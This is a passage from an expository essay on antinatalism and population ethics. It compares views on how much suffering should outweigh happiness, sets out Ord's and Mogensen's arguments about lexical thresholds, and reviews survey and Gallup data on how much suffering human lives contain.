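Conditional and unconditional antinatalists disagree about whether having children would still be wrong if lives contained very little suffering. The table below compares a life with 60 units of happiness and 2 of suffering to a life with the same happiness and no suffering. For antifrustrationism, units of happiness stand for satisfied desires and units of suffering for frustrated ones.

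| View | 60 happiness, 2 suffering | 60 happiness, no suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 on suffering | Worth 40: good to create | Worth 60: good to create |
| Weight of 1,000 on suffering | Worth −1,940: bad to create | Worth 60: good to create |
| The asymmetry argument | A harm to the child | Neither a harm nor a benefit |
| Antifrustrationism | Worse than no life | As good as no life |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Worth −2 | Worth 0 |

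Someone who gives suffering a weight of 1,000 opposes creating the first life as firmly as Benatar does, but her antinatalism is still conditional, because she would think the life good to create if its suffering fell below 0.06 units. Benatar thinks any suffering makes the life a harm, and he would be indifferent to creating it if it contained none.

A harm of 2 units is small, though, and a small harm to the child need not make the birth wrong. Benatar allows that some harmful acts are permissible, such as imprisoning murderers. Someone could accept everything in his table and still think the parents may have the child if they would otherwise be wretched for decades. To rule this out, an antinatalist could add a principle against using a person for other people's ends, or against imposing a burden on someone who cannot consent to it. Julio Cabrera and Seana Shiffrin have raised objections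 of this kind. Alternatively, the antinatalist could argue that in real life the harm is never small.

Benatar does the latter, claiming in a separate argument that most lives are much worse than the people living them think. As Harman reconstructs it, most lives are so bad overall that it is wrong to create them. A few are worth having, but nobody can know in advance which ones, and the risk is too great to take.

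This argument is conditional. If lives improved so much that parents could confidently expect their child to have a good life, the argument would give them no reason not to have children. Benatar is therefore an unconditional antinatalist about harm, but his conclusion that having children is always wrong, and not merely a slight harm that other reasons might outweigh, depends heavily on how bad lives actually are.

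Häyry's position also depends more on circumstances than it seems to. He never counts the child's happiness, so no amount of it could turn his duty against having children into a reason for having them. But if a child's needs would hardly ever go unmet, while her parents' need to decide for themselves was as strong as ever, weighing these needs for proportionality could easily favour the parents. Some couples would then be free to have children while others were not, the kind of selection he criticises in milder antinatalists.

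Under strict negative utilitarianism, having a child is never right for the child's own sake, but it can be right because of the suffering she will spare other people. The theory's antinatalism is therefore conditional, even though its claim that life never benefits the child is unconditional. If suffering became rare everywhere, then under this theory a new child would do very little harm, but she would also have very little suffering to prevent.

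## Can happiness make up for suffering?

Benatar and Häyry don't count a child's happiness as a reason to have her. Conditional antinatalists who argue from suffering do count it, but they give it less weight than suffering, and how much less determines which lives are worth creating. Happiness could be given anything from the same weight as suffering to no weight.

The modern debate grew out of a few remarks by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper thought that human suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help, and that we face no comparable call to make a contented person happier. He also thought that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when they belong to different people. In 1958 R. N. Smart named this view "negative utilitarianism" and attacked it, and Popper answered that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. His first claim, that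 relieving pain is more urgent than adding pleasure, requires only a finite weight on suffering, such as 2 or 10, but no finite weight is large enough for his second.

In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord sorts versions of negative utilitarianism by how much priority they give suffering over happiness. His "weak" version gives suffering a finite weight *w*, and his "absolute" version is strict negative utilitarianism.

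| Version | Can happiness make up for a pinprick? | Can it make up for extreme agony? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Yes, one for one | Yes, one for one |
| Weak | Yes, at a higher rate | Yes, at a higher rate |
| Lexical threshold | Yes | No |
| Lexical | No, but happiness breaks ties | No, but happiness breaks ties |
| Strict | No, happiness counts for nothing | No, happiness counts for nothing |

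Ord notes that some people sound like negative utilitarians even though they give happiness and suffering equal weight. Some of them think most lives contain more suffering than happiness, while others think only that relieving suffering is usually the most effective way to do good. Ord finds the second view perfectly reasonable and thinks it explains much of the appeal of negative utilitarianism.

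### Within one life and between lives

People accept suffering for the sake of happiness every day, for example by sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Ord's main objection to every form of negative utilitarianism is that it implies some of these trades are wrong even when everybody gains from them. Suppose each person in a town can accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, and that each of their lives would go better as a result. If suffering has a weight *w* of 3, the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5 per person. We would then have to prevent it, although it benefits everyone.

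A defender of the weight could reply that suffering is worse for people than they realise, so the bargain isn't good for them. But this reply raises a second objection from Ord, that happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. One could define a unit by its effect on a person's wellbeing or by its moral importance. If the units measure moral importance, one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering by definition, so a weight of 3 is meaningless. If they measure wellbeing, the weight is meaningful but permits the verdict about the town.

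The objection about units is weaker than it looks, because people can say how much weight they give particular experiences, as Althaus's Anna did for torture and depression. But if such a weight is a claim about what is good for the person who has those experiences, her considered opinion is strong evidence, including an opinion that she would gladly repeat her life.

Trades between people are different from trades within one life. The woman who runs for the bus gets to see the play herself, but making one child happy does not compensate another for her misery. Popper marked the same difference with the word "especially". It is a good reason to apply the weight only to whole lives that fall below the zero level, which also avoids the objection about the town. Anything that improves someone's life as a whole then raises the total, whatever the value of *w*, so a bargain that benefits everyone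 always counts as an improvement.

Ord suspects that some people who think they care especially about suffering really care about those who are badly off. He suggests asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor pain or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers to help the wretched person is giving priority to the worse off, since only the other choice reduces suffering. A weight on whole lives fits this preference, because it multiplies any gain to someone whose life is below zero, including a gain in happiness. The distinction makes little difference to a conditional antinatalist, because bad lives still count for more than good ones.

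A milder form of the objection returns when outcomes are uncertain. In the hundred births, each child's expected happiness exceeds their expected suffering by 39 units. A weight of 10 on whole lives still makes the births bad on balance, even though each child's prospects look favourable when happiness and suffering count equally. The antinatalist has to say that the few whose lives go badly matter more than everyone's average prospects, which is plausible, but her opponents deny it.

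### Pinpricks and agony

Ord argues against strict negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia of love and excitement with no suffering. Something threatens to reduce its people's pleasures to muzak and potatoes, again without suffering. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. To counter the lexical version, he supposes that someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, and that the scent of the rose already makes up for it. A believer in the lexical version would have to avert the prick even if that required reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes.

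Both cases are hard to answer, but they concern people who already exist and would lose what they have. Someone could agree that destroying the utopia's joys would be terrible and still deny that those joys were a reason to create its people. That denial is the neutral view, and Ord suggests it may be what motivates some people who call themselves negative utilitarians.

His objection to the practical consequences also depends on whose life is in question. He argues that anyone who thinks the average life has negative value must regard an early death as a great benefit to the person who dies, and must think that the best health service saves as few lives as possible. An antinatalist who opposes killing because it violates people's rights can still condemn murder. But if she thinks an ordinary person's remaining years are bad for that person, she can't use rights to explain why a doctor should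 work so hard to extend them. Her position is easier to defend if she says that the suffering that counts against ordinary births falls mostly in a minority of very bad lives.

The lexical threshold version draws the most support from horror at particular events. Ord quotes the philosopher David Pearce, who denied that any amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz. Ord replies that justifying an atrocity suggests a deliberate connection between it and the good meant to excuse it, while outweighing suffering requires no such connection. He also distrusts our feelings about numbers this large, since a million people's suffering feels much the same to us as a billion's.

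In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child in a filthy room, hungry and alone. Most citizens accept this when they learn of it, but a few walk away and never return. Jamie Mayerfeld, who defended a moral asymmetry between happiness and suffering in the 1990s, thought that a similar case from William James supported a threshold. He thought his reaction to the case would be the same even if nobody used the one person's suffering as a means to the happiness of the rest.

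Mogensen doesn't share that reaction. He thinks readers side with those who leave because the city wrongs the child and staying would make them complicit. Leaving doesn't help the child, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to make the world better. He imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that her suffering is unconnected to the city's happiness except that rescuing her would destroy that happiness. In that case, he doesn't find it obvious that the happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue.

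Vinding replied in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* that the child's suffering, though horrific, is mild compared with the worst that people endure, so someone who believes in a threshold might place it well below that threshold. He also objected to a test that involves destroying a city, because a person can think destruction very bad without thinking that happy lives outweigh agony. He would rather start from a world with no people and ask whether it is good to create both the happy people and the tormented one. That question is closer to the one prospective parents face, and people disagree about it just as much.

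### Mogensen's proof

In his paper, which *The Journal of Philosophy* published in 2024, Mogensen also gives an argument for a lexical threshold that doesn't rely on any reaction to Omelas. It compares lives of extreme torture with lives that are barely bad, meaning that they fall only just below the zero level. It has two main premises:

- **The torture premise.** There is some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, that would be worse than any number of barely bad lives.
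- **The outweighing premise.** However many good lives we add to a world, and however good they are, the addition makes the world worse if enough bad lives come with it, even barely bad ones.

He also assumes that the ranking of populations is complete, transitive and separable. It is complete if, for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. It is transitive if, whenever population A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. It is separable if adding the same people to both populations never changes how they compare.

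The proof begins by showing that even *one* tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones. Suppose this were false, and one tortured life (T) were at least as good as a million barely bad lives (B). Separability lets us add the same lives to both sides, once with a tortured life and once with a million barely bad ones:

2 T is at least as good as 1 T + 1 million B

1 T + 1 million B is at least as good as 2 million B

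By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two million barely bad lives. By the same steps, three are at least as good as three million, and eventually ten billion are at least as good as ten thousand trillion, which contradicts the torture premise. Since the ranking is complete, one tortured life must be worse than a million barely bad lives, and the same reasoning applies to any other number in place of a million.

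However many blissful lives are added to the present world, the outweighing premise implies that also adding some number of barely bad lives, perhaps an enormous one, would make the world worse than it is now. Replacing all those barely bad lives with a single tortured one would be worse still, because one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. So adding the blissful lives together with one tortured life makes the world worse, however many blissful lives there are.

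### What it costs to deny a premise

Few people will want to give up transitivity, and Mogensen says he can't take that option seriously. Giving up separability would make the value of a birth depend on people it doesn't affect. The average view, on which a population is better the higher its average welfare, has this result. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

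Completeness is easier to doubt, since those who hold the neutral view already deny it. But dropping it doesn't help much. The other assumptions still imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones. They also imply that adding good lives together with even one tortured life makes a world either worse than it was or incommensurate with it. Someone who drops completeness can therefore deny that a generation of births containing one tortured life makes the world worse, but can't claim that it makes the world better or leaves it equally good.

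The torture premise is the one that anyone who gives suffering a finite weight must reject. Suppose a tortured life has a welfare of −100 and a barely bad life a welfare of −1. With *w* at 10 they count as −1,000 and −10, and with *w* at 50 as −5,000 and −50. Either way, 101 barely bad lives are worse than one tortured life. The weight makes no difference because it changes how suffering compares with happiness, not how bad lives compare with each other. Strict negative utilitarians must reject the premise too, since enough small sufferings can add up to any total.

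The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population in lifelong agony, a large enough population of people whose lives are almost worth living would be worse. Many find this at least as hard to believe as the original Repugnant Conclusion, though the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson couldn't see what was repugnant about it. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel points out that Tännsjö's defence of the original makes the reverse harder to accept. If, as Tännsjö claims, affluent people today have lives barely worth living, then a life just short of worth living is only slightly worse than theirs, yet enough such lives would be worse than billions of people tortured from birth to death.

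People who reject the outweighing premise must believe that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of barely bad lives. One theory with this result gives each life two numbers, the first for deep and important things, such as meaning or autonomy, and the second for trivial pleasures and pains. It ranks populations by their total of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose an excellent life is (5, 20), a barely bad life (0, −1) and a tortured life (−5, −50). One excellent life and a billion barely bad ones have a first total of 5, so adding them all is an improvement. Two excellent lives and a tortured one also have a first total of 5, so on this theory good lives can make up for torture.

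This is probably the best reply for a pronatalist. It keeps the torture premise, avoids both repugnant conclusions and allows a generation to be good overall even if some lives in it are terrible. But it implies that one person's excellent life makes up for a billion people whose lives are bad for them, which is hard to accept if we imagine explaining it to those billion people. Mogensen adds that the outweighing premise matters beyond births. There are about 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish, and if such animals have lives just short of worth living, the premise could mean that the suffering in the world outweighs its happiness.

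### Gradual steps and tiny risks

Anyone who believes in a lexical threshold also has to say where it lies. Ord asks us to imagine a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If happiness can make up for the pinprick but not for the agony, then either there are two nearly identical pains of which one is infinitely worse, or there is some number of pinpricks where adding one more makes an infinite difference, or there is some small amount of value that no amount of happiness can reach. Ord finds all three unintuitive, but concedes that someone might accept one of them if necessary.

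Nebel considers a parallel problem about a series of lives that runs from excellent to mediocre, and his two answers also work for pain. First, if some comparisons have no answer, no pain in the series has to be worse than every amount of the next milder one. There only has to be a point where no amount of the milder pain is worse than a single case of the stronger, which is still surprising, but less so. Second, words like "agony" and "excellent" are vague. We can't say which grain of sand turns a pile into a heap, but we don't conclude that there are no heaps. Nebel adds that ordinary totalists have a similar problem. If each life in a series contains a nanosecond less pleasure than the one before, some nanosecond must separate lives worth living from lives that are not.

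The comparison with totalism only partly works. A life that falls just below the zero level goes from slightly good to slightly bad, but a pain that crosses a lexical threshold goes from something that a happy year could make up for to something that nothing could. Nebel's stronger point is that common morality already gives vague distinctions great importance. Most people think it wrong to kill one person and use his organs to save two others, but perhaps not to save a million, and no one can name the number at which the answer changes.

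The other difficulty is risk, which Nebel considers the most serious problem for lexical views. He takes it from Michael Huemer, who asks how probable an outcome of overriding importance must be before it takes precedence over smaller goods. If any chance of a tortured life takes precedence, this again makes every birth wrong. If only certainty is enough, the priority given to preventing such lives never affects a decision, because no couple is ever certain. If there is a cut-off, say ten in 100,000, two births may each be acceptable although the pair is not. A fertility doctor may help either of two couples who each have a risk of nine in 100,000, but not both, since the chance that at least one child will have a tortured life is nearly eighteen in 100,000.

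Nebel softens the cut-off by holding that we must avoid the overriding harm when its probability is above the cut-off, but may choose whether to avoid it when the probability is below. We can then have a duty about two acts together without a separate duty about each. He compares a man who has promised two cookies to a friend's two children and has eaten one cookie. The man has done wrong, but eating the second may add nothing to the wrong. This makes the doctor's position less paradoxical, but the view also permits us to give up any number of small benefits to avoid the smallest chance of disaster, which Nebel admits isn't entirely welcome.

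He answers that tiny probabilities cause trouble for everyone. A demon offers a choice between torturing 10³⁰¹ people and tossing a coin until it lands heads, up to some maximum number of tosses. If the first toss is heads, the demon tortures two people, and the number doubles with each further toss. The coin leads to fewer victims unless it lands tails about a thousand times in a row. But if the maximum is high enough, the coin has the higher expected number of victims, so anyone who simply adds up expected suffering must choose the certain torture of 10³⁰¹ people. A couple who give suffering a finite weight therefore face the problem too, but only in far stranger cases than a couple who believe in a threshold.

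### What surveys have found

Many of these arguments appeal to what people find plausible, so it matters what people think. In 2001 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people to imagine a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, pressing it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and in the other it would give ten people a minute each. All 14 refused to press it. In the first version, the smallest amount of pleasure that anyone said would change their mind was 800 minutes. In the second version, all but one said that no number of people would be enough.

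That was a tiny sample, and pressing the button harms one person for the sake of others, which many people reject whatever the totals. Caviola and colleagues wanted to know how people judge states of the world, apart from what they would do to bring them about. Across nine experiments with 5,776 participants, three asked what percentage of people in a world would have to be happy, or what percentage of their time people would have to spend happy, for it to be better that the world exist than not. These are the average answers, with the ratio of happy to unhappy that each implies:

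| Happiness compared with suffering | Happy share required | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love, against like torture: people | 76% | 3.1 |
| Like falling in love, against like torture: time within each life | 75% | 3.0 |
| Extreme, against extreme | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild, against extreme | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme, against mild | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild, against mild | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild and equally intense: people | 62% | 1.6 |
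| Mild and equally intense: time within each life | 60% | 1.5 |

Respondents gave nearly the same answers about trading happiness against suffering within one life as between people, although philosophers have good reasons to treat the two differently. They also required a larger share of happiness when both feelings were extreme than when both were mild. This fits a weight on suffering that rises with intensity, but the difference was only borderline significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

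The answers about mild and equally intense feelings are the most informative. Caviola and colleagues told participants that the people in the imagined world would regard an hour of the good feeling and an hour of the bad one as exactly neutral. On average, participants still wanted about 1.5 hours of happiness for each hour of suffering. Taken literally, this ratio implies that a life that is 55 per cent happy is bad, although the person living it would call it good. Ord's objection about bargains that benefit everyone therefore applies to the average answer. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, the lowest whole number that favours happiness, so many respondents gave the two equal weight.

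Other answers can't be read as weights. In the comparisons of extreme and mild feelings, the researchers rated the worst suffering −100 and very mild happiness +1. Someone who multiplied these values by the share of people with each feeling, and gave both sides equal weight, would want more than 99 per cent of people to be mildly happy before accepting a world where the rest suffer extremely. The average answer was 82 per cent, which would imply that suffering counts for much less than happiness. For extreme happiness and mild suffering, the average answer was 62 per cent, which would imply that suffering counts about 160 times as much as happiness. Respondents plainly weren't multiplying, and probably started from the idea of a majority and adjusted it a little.

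In two other experiments, participants judged whether adding one person made a world better or worse. One experiment began with a million people whose lives were neutral. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), participants on average rated adding an extremely happy person at 5.1 and an extremely unhappy person at 3.1, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. In the other experiment, ratings showed the same symmetry for an empty world and for a world of ten billion, but were stronger for the empty one. Participants didn't regard creating a happy person as neutral, which counts against the idea that the neutral view is common sense. The symmetry is weaker evidence against giving suffering great weight, because ratings on a seven-point scale don't show whether someone thinks agony is twice or fifty times as bad as bliss is good.

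In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) described a happy family with two children whose parents were undecided about a third, and asked respondents whether various facts should count morally for or against having the baby. About three-quarters thought that both an especially happy life and an especially miserable one were relevant, and 12 to 15 per cent thought only the misery was. Some of those who counted both seemed to give the misery more importance. Respondents who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were less affected by the order of the questions, and Spears took this as a reason to distrust the quick intuition that happiness is irrelevant.

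Respondents may also have counted a baby's happiness in favour of having her for reasons unrelated to the value of creating happy people. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, suggested that they may have thought of the joy she would bring her family, or of her parents' relief at learning she would be happy. Or they may have thought that her happiness would make up for the bad things in her life without being a reason to have her. Pummer calls this a permitting reason, and the survey gave respondents no way to express it. Aaron also noted that in a later experiment, in which each respondent saw only one possible quality of life, no more than about 47 per cent counted even the best possible life in favour of having the child.

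Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, accepted that no questionnaire is perfect, but asked whether an intuition that takes so much philosophy to isolate is an intuition at all. He had wanted to test whether nearly everyone shares the asymmetry, and never thought statistics could show it to be false. This is a fair view of such surveys, which can undermine a philosopher who argues from what everybody believes. His results damage that kind of argument even if the true figure is a half instead of three-quarters.

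Bruers (2025) was one of two specialists who assessed the study by Caviola and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of existing research. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers praised the work but thought its results contradictory, because participants seemed to give suffering extra weight in some experiments and not in others. According to a summary by Reinstein, Bruers suspected that the wording might explain the inconsistency. The researchers had asked what share of happy people would make a world "overall positive", but not what share of unhappy people would make it "overall negative". Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might want a clear majority before using either phrase. If asked only the first question, they would appear to give suffering extra weight. This explanation is plausible, and asking both questions would test it.

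The second reviewer, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), doubted that answers given within a utilitarian framework reveal what people really value. In one experiment, fewer than half of the participants could tell that two populations had the same total happiness. The reviewer also objected to inferring what "people believe" from averages, since the average of several moral positions may be a position nobody holds. Caviola and colleagues had warned against drawing moral conclusions directly from their results. Their participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the 1,000 at −100, apparently because the average was better.

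The averages still give a rough idea of ordinary opinion. Ratios of 1.5 to 3 are below the weight at which the hundred invented births become bad, which is about 3.3 per unit, or 7.5 on whole lives. Caviola and colleagues did find in preliminary work that people demand more happiness when asked whether they would press a button to create a world than when asked whether it is good, and having a child is more like pressing the button. Even so, to persuade most people, a conditional antinatalist has to argue for a higher weight than they already give to suffering, or show that actual lives contain much more suffering than the invented ones.

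## How much suffering do human lives contain?

The hundred invented births produced ten bad lives, and about 3.3 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. Nobody can measure these quantities directly in real people, so researchers ask people how their lives are going. The largest survey of this kind, the Gallup World Poll, covers about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in most countries each year. Interviewers ask them to imagine a ladder with rungs numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which rung they are on.

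Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) averaged the answers from 2023 to 2025 in each of 147 countries in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report. Finland had the highest average, 7.76, and Afghanistan the lowest, 1.45. The average was below 5 in 46 countries, including India, Pakistan and Nigeria, but below 3 only in Afghanistan.

National averages hide the unhappiest people. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, gives the share of the world's adults on each rung, based on polls from 2005 to 2011:

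| Rung | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (%) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 26.2 | 14.7 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Over 18 per cent of people were on rung 3 or below. These polls are old, but the shares are probably similar today because the world average has changed little. It was 5.3 then, dipped to 5.1 by 2019 and was 5.4 in 2023–2025.

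Gallup also publishes a "suffering" rate, which counts only people who put both their present life and the life they expect in five years on rung 4 or below. Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* reports that 12 per cent of the world's adults were suffering in 2023, while 29 per cent were "thriving". The older polls had 31 per cent on rung 4 or below for the present alone, which suggests that many people who rate their lives poorly expect them to improve. Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives* gives a suffering rate of 7 per cent for 2024, down from 12 per cent in 2014, but it uses the median country's rate, which gives India no more weight than Iceland.

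### What people feel from day to day

People can approve of their lives and still spend much of the day in discomfort. In Gallup's *State of the World’s Emotional Health 2026*, 38 per cent of respondents in 2025 reported worry during a lot of the previous day, 36 per cent stress, 33 per cent physical pain, 26 per cent sadness and 23 per cent anger. All five have become more common since 2006, and pain has risen most, by ten percentage points.

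Helliwell and colleagues nevertheless found positive emotions more than twice as frequent as negative ones. This finding is too crude to give the ratio of happiness to suffering. It compares laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting with worry, sadness and anger, and leaves out stress and physical pain. People also answer only yes or no, so a day of mild worry counts as much as a day of terror. If the ratio of happiness to suffering were the same as this ratio of emotions, ordinary life would be slightly good with suffering weighted twice as heavily as happiness, and probably bad with it weighted three times as heavily.

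Experience sampling comes closer to measuring the happiness and suffering in a life. Researchers prompt volunteers at random moments and ask how they feel, so the answers depend much less on memory. Contestabile thinks it is unclear whether such methods would change the worldwide picture, and nobody has used them on a scale close to that of the World Poll. They also tend to miss extreme suffering, since people in agony are unlikely to stop and answer a prompt.

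Another approach is to ask people whether they are glad to exist. Gallup once asked American teenagers whether they agreed with three statements: that they would choose their life the way it is, that they wished they were somebody else, and that they wished they had never been born. Of those asked, 76 per cent said they would choose their own life. The others do not necessarily regret being born, because someone who envies a friend's life may still prefer their own to none. American teenagers are also not representative of the rest of the world.

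All these surveys miss some of the worst lives. The World Poll leaves out children under 15, including any who die after a painful illness, and it rarely reaches people who are very ill. Contestabile lists people in extreme poverty, homeless people, disabled people and refugees as groups that polls probably undercount. The groups' sizes add up to about 2.5 billion, but the groups overlap and many of their members answer surveys, so he sensibly doesn't use the figure in his calculations.

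In a Swedish survey of people aged 65 and over, 1.8 per cent of respondents were in a state of health that a British scoring system ranks below being dead, according to *People in states worse than dead*. A third of this group were 85 or older, compared with 14 per cent of the other respondents. The true share may be higher, because a third of those approached did not reply, and the oldest people and those on low incomes were less likely to respond.

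Many of those people may have had good lives until then. A rung on the ladder describes only how someone's life is going now. Someone on rung 1 during a divorce or a famine may be on rung 7 ten years later. So the share of people having a terrible year is probably larger than the share whose lives are terrible as a whole.

### Where zero lies on the ladder

To judge which rungs represent good or bad lives, we need to know which rung corresponds to the zero level. Economists call this the neutral point, and they need it to compare saving lives with improving them. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of saving someone who will live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, the benefit is 30 × (7 − 5) = 60 units. If it is 2, the benefit is 30 × (7 − 2) = 150 units.

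They collected eight attempts to find the neutral point by asking people. The last column of the table uses world figures for 2005 to 2011 to show the share of adults who were on a rung below each result.

| What the question was about | Answer | Respondents | Adults below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 1.7% |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK | 4.2% |
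| Trading length of life for quality | 2.00 | 75, UK | 4.2% |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 8.9% |
| When being alive is better than being dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK | 8.9% |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 8.9% |
| The balance of satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK | 57.1% |
| The minimum acceptable for an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK | 71.8% |

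The match is rough, because several of these studies used a scale of life satisfaction, on which people tend to score about half a point higher than on the ladder. Even so, the estimated share of bad lives runs from under 2 per cent to over 70 per cent, depending mostly on the question asked. The share of people below the neutral point more than doubles with each step from 1 to 4, rising from 1.7 per cent to 4.2, 8.9 and then 18.4, and reaches 30.9 per cent at 5. MacAskill, who thinks the neutral point may be as low as 1 or 2, tentatively suggested that something like 10 per cent of people have lives with negative wellbeing.

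Asking more people won't settle the matter if the questions are about different things. Two of the results in the table come from a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation. Respondents put the point at which they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life at 5.3, but the point at which they would be indifferent between being alive and being dead at only about 1.3. Someone who rates her life at 3 may be dissatisfied with it and still want very much to go on living.

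Dupret and Plant see problems with every choice of neutral point. If it is 5, extending the lives of a very large number of people would be bad for them. If it is 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can score below 0. A number in between avoids both results but is hard to justify in principle. They suggest the right choice depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing consists of happiness, the neutral point on a happiness scale is naturally the middle, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If it consists of being satisfied with your life, people may be entitled to decide for themselves where their lives stop being worth living.

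Most of these questions don't address the choice prospective parents face, which is whether to start a life. People who compare being alive with dying may be thinking of the children who depend on them, or may be afraid, so their answers concern which lives are worth continuing. The question about saving people from non-existence comes closest to measuring which lives people think are worth starting, and its answer, 2.54, is almost the same as the 2.39 for saving people from dying. This is some evidence that ordinary people don't apply a much higher standard to starting a life, though respondents may well have taken "non-existence" to mean death.

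A scale can also have a cut-off unrelated to the zero level. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report Summary 2026* sets a "Happiness Poverty Line" at a life satisfaction of 5 or below, which includes 12 per cent of people in England and 14 per cent in Wales. Governments may have good reason to help those people, but that does not mean their parents were wrong to have them.

### Contestabile's recalculation

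Contestabile puts the neutral point at 5 and asks whether the world contains more happiness or more suffering. He multiplies the percentage of people on each rung by the rung's distance from 5:

happiness: (14.7 × 1) + (11.9 × 2) + (9.7 × 3) + (3.3 × 4) + (3.3 × 5) = 97.3

suffering: (12.5 × 1) + (9.5 × 2) + (4.7 × 3) + (2.5 × 4) + (1.7 × 5) = 64.1

If happiness and suffering count equally, total happiness is much greater. But Caviola and colleagues found that people want between 1.5 and 3 times as much happiness as suffering before they call a world good. Contestabile therefore gives rung 4 a weight of 1.5 and rung 0 a weight of 3, with evenly spaced weights for the rungs between. This raises total suffering to 137.9, which is 58.6 per cent of happiness and suffering combined, so he concludes that suffering predominates.

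The result is sensitive to the weights. If all the lower rungs get the same weight, the balance turns negative when that weight exceeds about 1.52 (97.3 ÷ 64.1). The lowest weight from the surveys, 1.5, would leave the balance barely positive.

It is much more sensitive to the neutral point. Repeating the sum with other neutral points gives the weight on lives below zero at which the total turns negative:

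| Neutral point | Weight at which the total turns negative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256 |
| 2 | 57 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | negative even with equal weights |

If the neutral point is 2 or 3, the total is negative only when suffering gets a weight far above any of the averages in the main surveys, while a neutral point of 6 makes the total negative without any extra weight. The disagreement about Contestabile's conclusion is therefore largely about where to put the neutral point.

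He considers the objection that people just below the middle of the ladder are not really suffering. He replies that if we leave them out, we must also leave out the people just above the middle, and that with his weights suffering still outweighs happiness at every distance from 5. This is true, but it assumes that 5 is the neutral point. MacAskill argues that the neutral point is lower, in which case many people on rungs 3 and 4 belong on the positive side of the sum.

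Contestabile's better reply to that objection is that there are two neutral points. One is where happiness and suffering balance, which he puts in the middle of the ladder. The other is where life becomes preferable to not existing, which may be as low as rung 1, because people often prefer a life of moderate suffering to no life. This fits the survey answers well, but it weakens any antinatalist use of his result. If people on rung 3 are right to think their lives worth having, then a life can contain more suffering than happiness and still be worth having. Contestabile accepts that this is a strong objection to concluding that humanity should not exist, and adds that happiness might outweigh suffering in future.

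An antinatalist who thinks only happiness and suffering matter in a life could reply that these people are mistaken. If so, the middle of the ladder would be the correct zero point, and nearly a third of adults were below it, at least when they answered.

Contestabile thinks the weights reflect how much more intensely people feel suffering than happiness. But a woman who puts herself on rung 6 has presumably already considered how bad her bad times felt, so adding a weight for the same reason would count her suffering twice. The weights avoid this problem if they instead express a moral judgement about trade-offs between people.

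The ladder itself is also open to doubt. People may think of wealth and status when they picture a ladder, so someone who is poor but content may choose a low rung. Answers from different countries may not be comparable either. According to *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025), people in African countries scored on average 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's poll on the same life satisfaction question. In another survey, Egypt ranked near the top of 22 countries for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, although the same people had answered both questions. Differences of this size are larger than the one-step changes that transform Contestabile's result. He replies that if the data are too poor to show that suffering predominates, they are also too poor to show that happiness does. That is fair, and the poor data weaken the case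 of confident pronatalists as much as his own.

### Do people overrate their lives?

Benatar thinks that even accurate surveys would mislead us, because people judge their own lives to be much better than they are. He points out that much of an ordinary day involves hunger, thirst, tiredness, a full bladder, or being too hot or too cold, and that people notice little of this when they sum up their lives. He also observes that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure.

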